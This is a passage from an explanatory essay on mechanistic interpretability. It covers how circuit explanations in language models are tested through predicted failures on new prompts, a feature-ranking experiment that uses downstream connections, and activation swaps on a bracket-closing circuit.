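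Their main example is a hypothetical translation model. Suppose every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men. Both descriptions fit every training sentence. Only sentences about female doctors, or men in other jobs, can distinguish them. Drori's same-gender prompts distinguished two pronoun rules in the same way.

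The argument is persuasive about which prompts to choose, but it includes no measured success rate. Lee and colleagues find that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three of their standards. They also note that an explanation can fail on the unfamiliar inputs where a prediction would be most useful.

A predicted failure is also weak evidence for a circuit if people could have predicted it without knowing the circuit. A fair test therefore compares the circuit's predictions with those people make without it. Many language models do worse on long inputs, so someone who had never seen the bracket circuit might well have guessed that long lists would cause trouble. Fewer people would have guessed that the model would close a nested list as if it were flat, and fewer still that a bracket in a comment would cause the opposite error.

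The bracket attacks have an advantage over the test that Zhang and colleagues recommend as necessary, which is checking whether a circuit reproduces a model's known errors. A circuit can be adjusted until it matches known errors, but Gao and colleagues used the circuit to find errors that weren't in their task data.

### How much do connections improve predictions?

A small experiment in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* measures how much it helps to know a circuit. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. Goel, Kauvar and Turner found features that look nearly identical by these measures but have different effects.

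For example, two features both respond to the word "green" and to contexts about the colour, and both are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the second changes nothing. Their connections to later features reflect this difference. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second leads mostly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software.

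This suggested a prompt on which the apparently useless feature should matter. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from `00FF00` (green) to `0000FF` (blue). They used the connections to predict which prompt would make the feature matter, then tested the prediction with an intervention.

To see whether connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, suppressing just one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information, and the score was

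score = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random ranking would average 0.5 (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it makes likelier | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
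| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than chance. Adding connections helped, but in a group of five, a score of 0.355 still puts the right feature between second and third place on average. With ten groups, moving the right feature from last to first in a single group would change the average by about 0.1, as much as adding connections did. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and the problem as far from solved. The hex-code prediction is more impressive than the average, but it is one chosen example.

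### Prompts and swaps on the same hypothesis

A prompt test shows what the intact model does, with any backups and interactions in place. It also needs no access to the weights, so an attack derived from a sparse model is easy to try on a dense one. But changing a prompt changes many activations at once, so the test can't identify which component was responsible. Even without an intervention, a sufficiently strange prompt might activate a pathway that normal code leaves inactive. The output would still be the model's real behavior, but it might be weak evidence of how the model handles normal code.

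A swap can change one component while leaving everything before it the same. In the bracket circuit, a researcher could run the model on a short and a long nested list, then insert channel 1249's value from the short run into the long run, after layer 3 has added its contribution. If dilution of this channel causes the mistake, the model should write `]]` again. The close correlation Gao and colleagues found makes this explanation likely, but the swap would test it directly.

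A swap could even produce an answer that neither run gives. Using the invented numbers from before, the two prompts would be:

| Run | Comment | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No bracket | 1 | 25 | 0.040 | `]` |
| Source | Stray `[` | 2 | 45 | 0.044 | `]` |
| Base after the swap | Bracket signal from the source | 2 | 25 | 0.080 | `]]` |

The researcher copies only the value that head 125 reads at the stray bracket into the matching position in the base run. A head in layer 3 repeats the averaging, so its value at that position should be copied too. Both original lists are flat and both runs output `]`, so the source can't have supplied a finished `]]`. The new answer would come from averaging the source's bracket signal over the base's shorter context. No published result seems to cover this swap or the previous one.

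Using both methods on one hypothesis is worthwhile because different errors make them succeed:

| What the model actually does | Predicted mistakes on new prompts? | Predicted answers after swaps? |
|---|---|---|
| Averages brackets in the proposed heads | Yes | Yes |
| Averages brackets in other heads | Yes | No |
| Counts correctly, but the swap opens a hidden pathway | No | Yes |

A rival circuit can pass both tests only if it makes the same unusual mistakes as the proposed circuit and responds the same way when a researcher changes the proposed heads.
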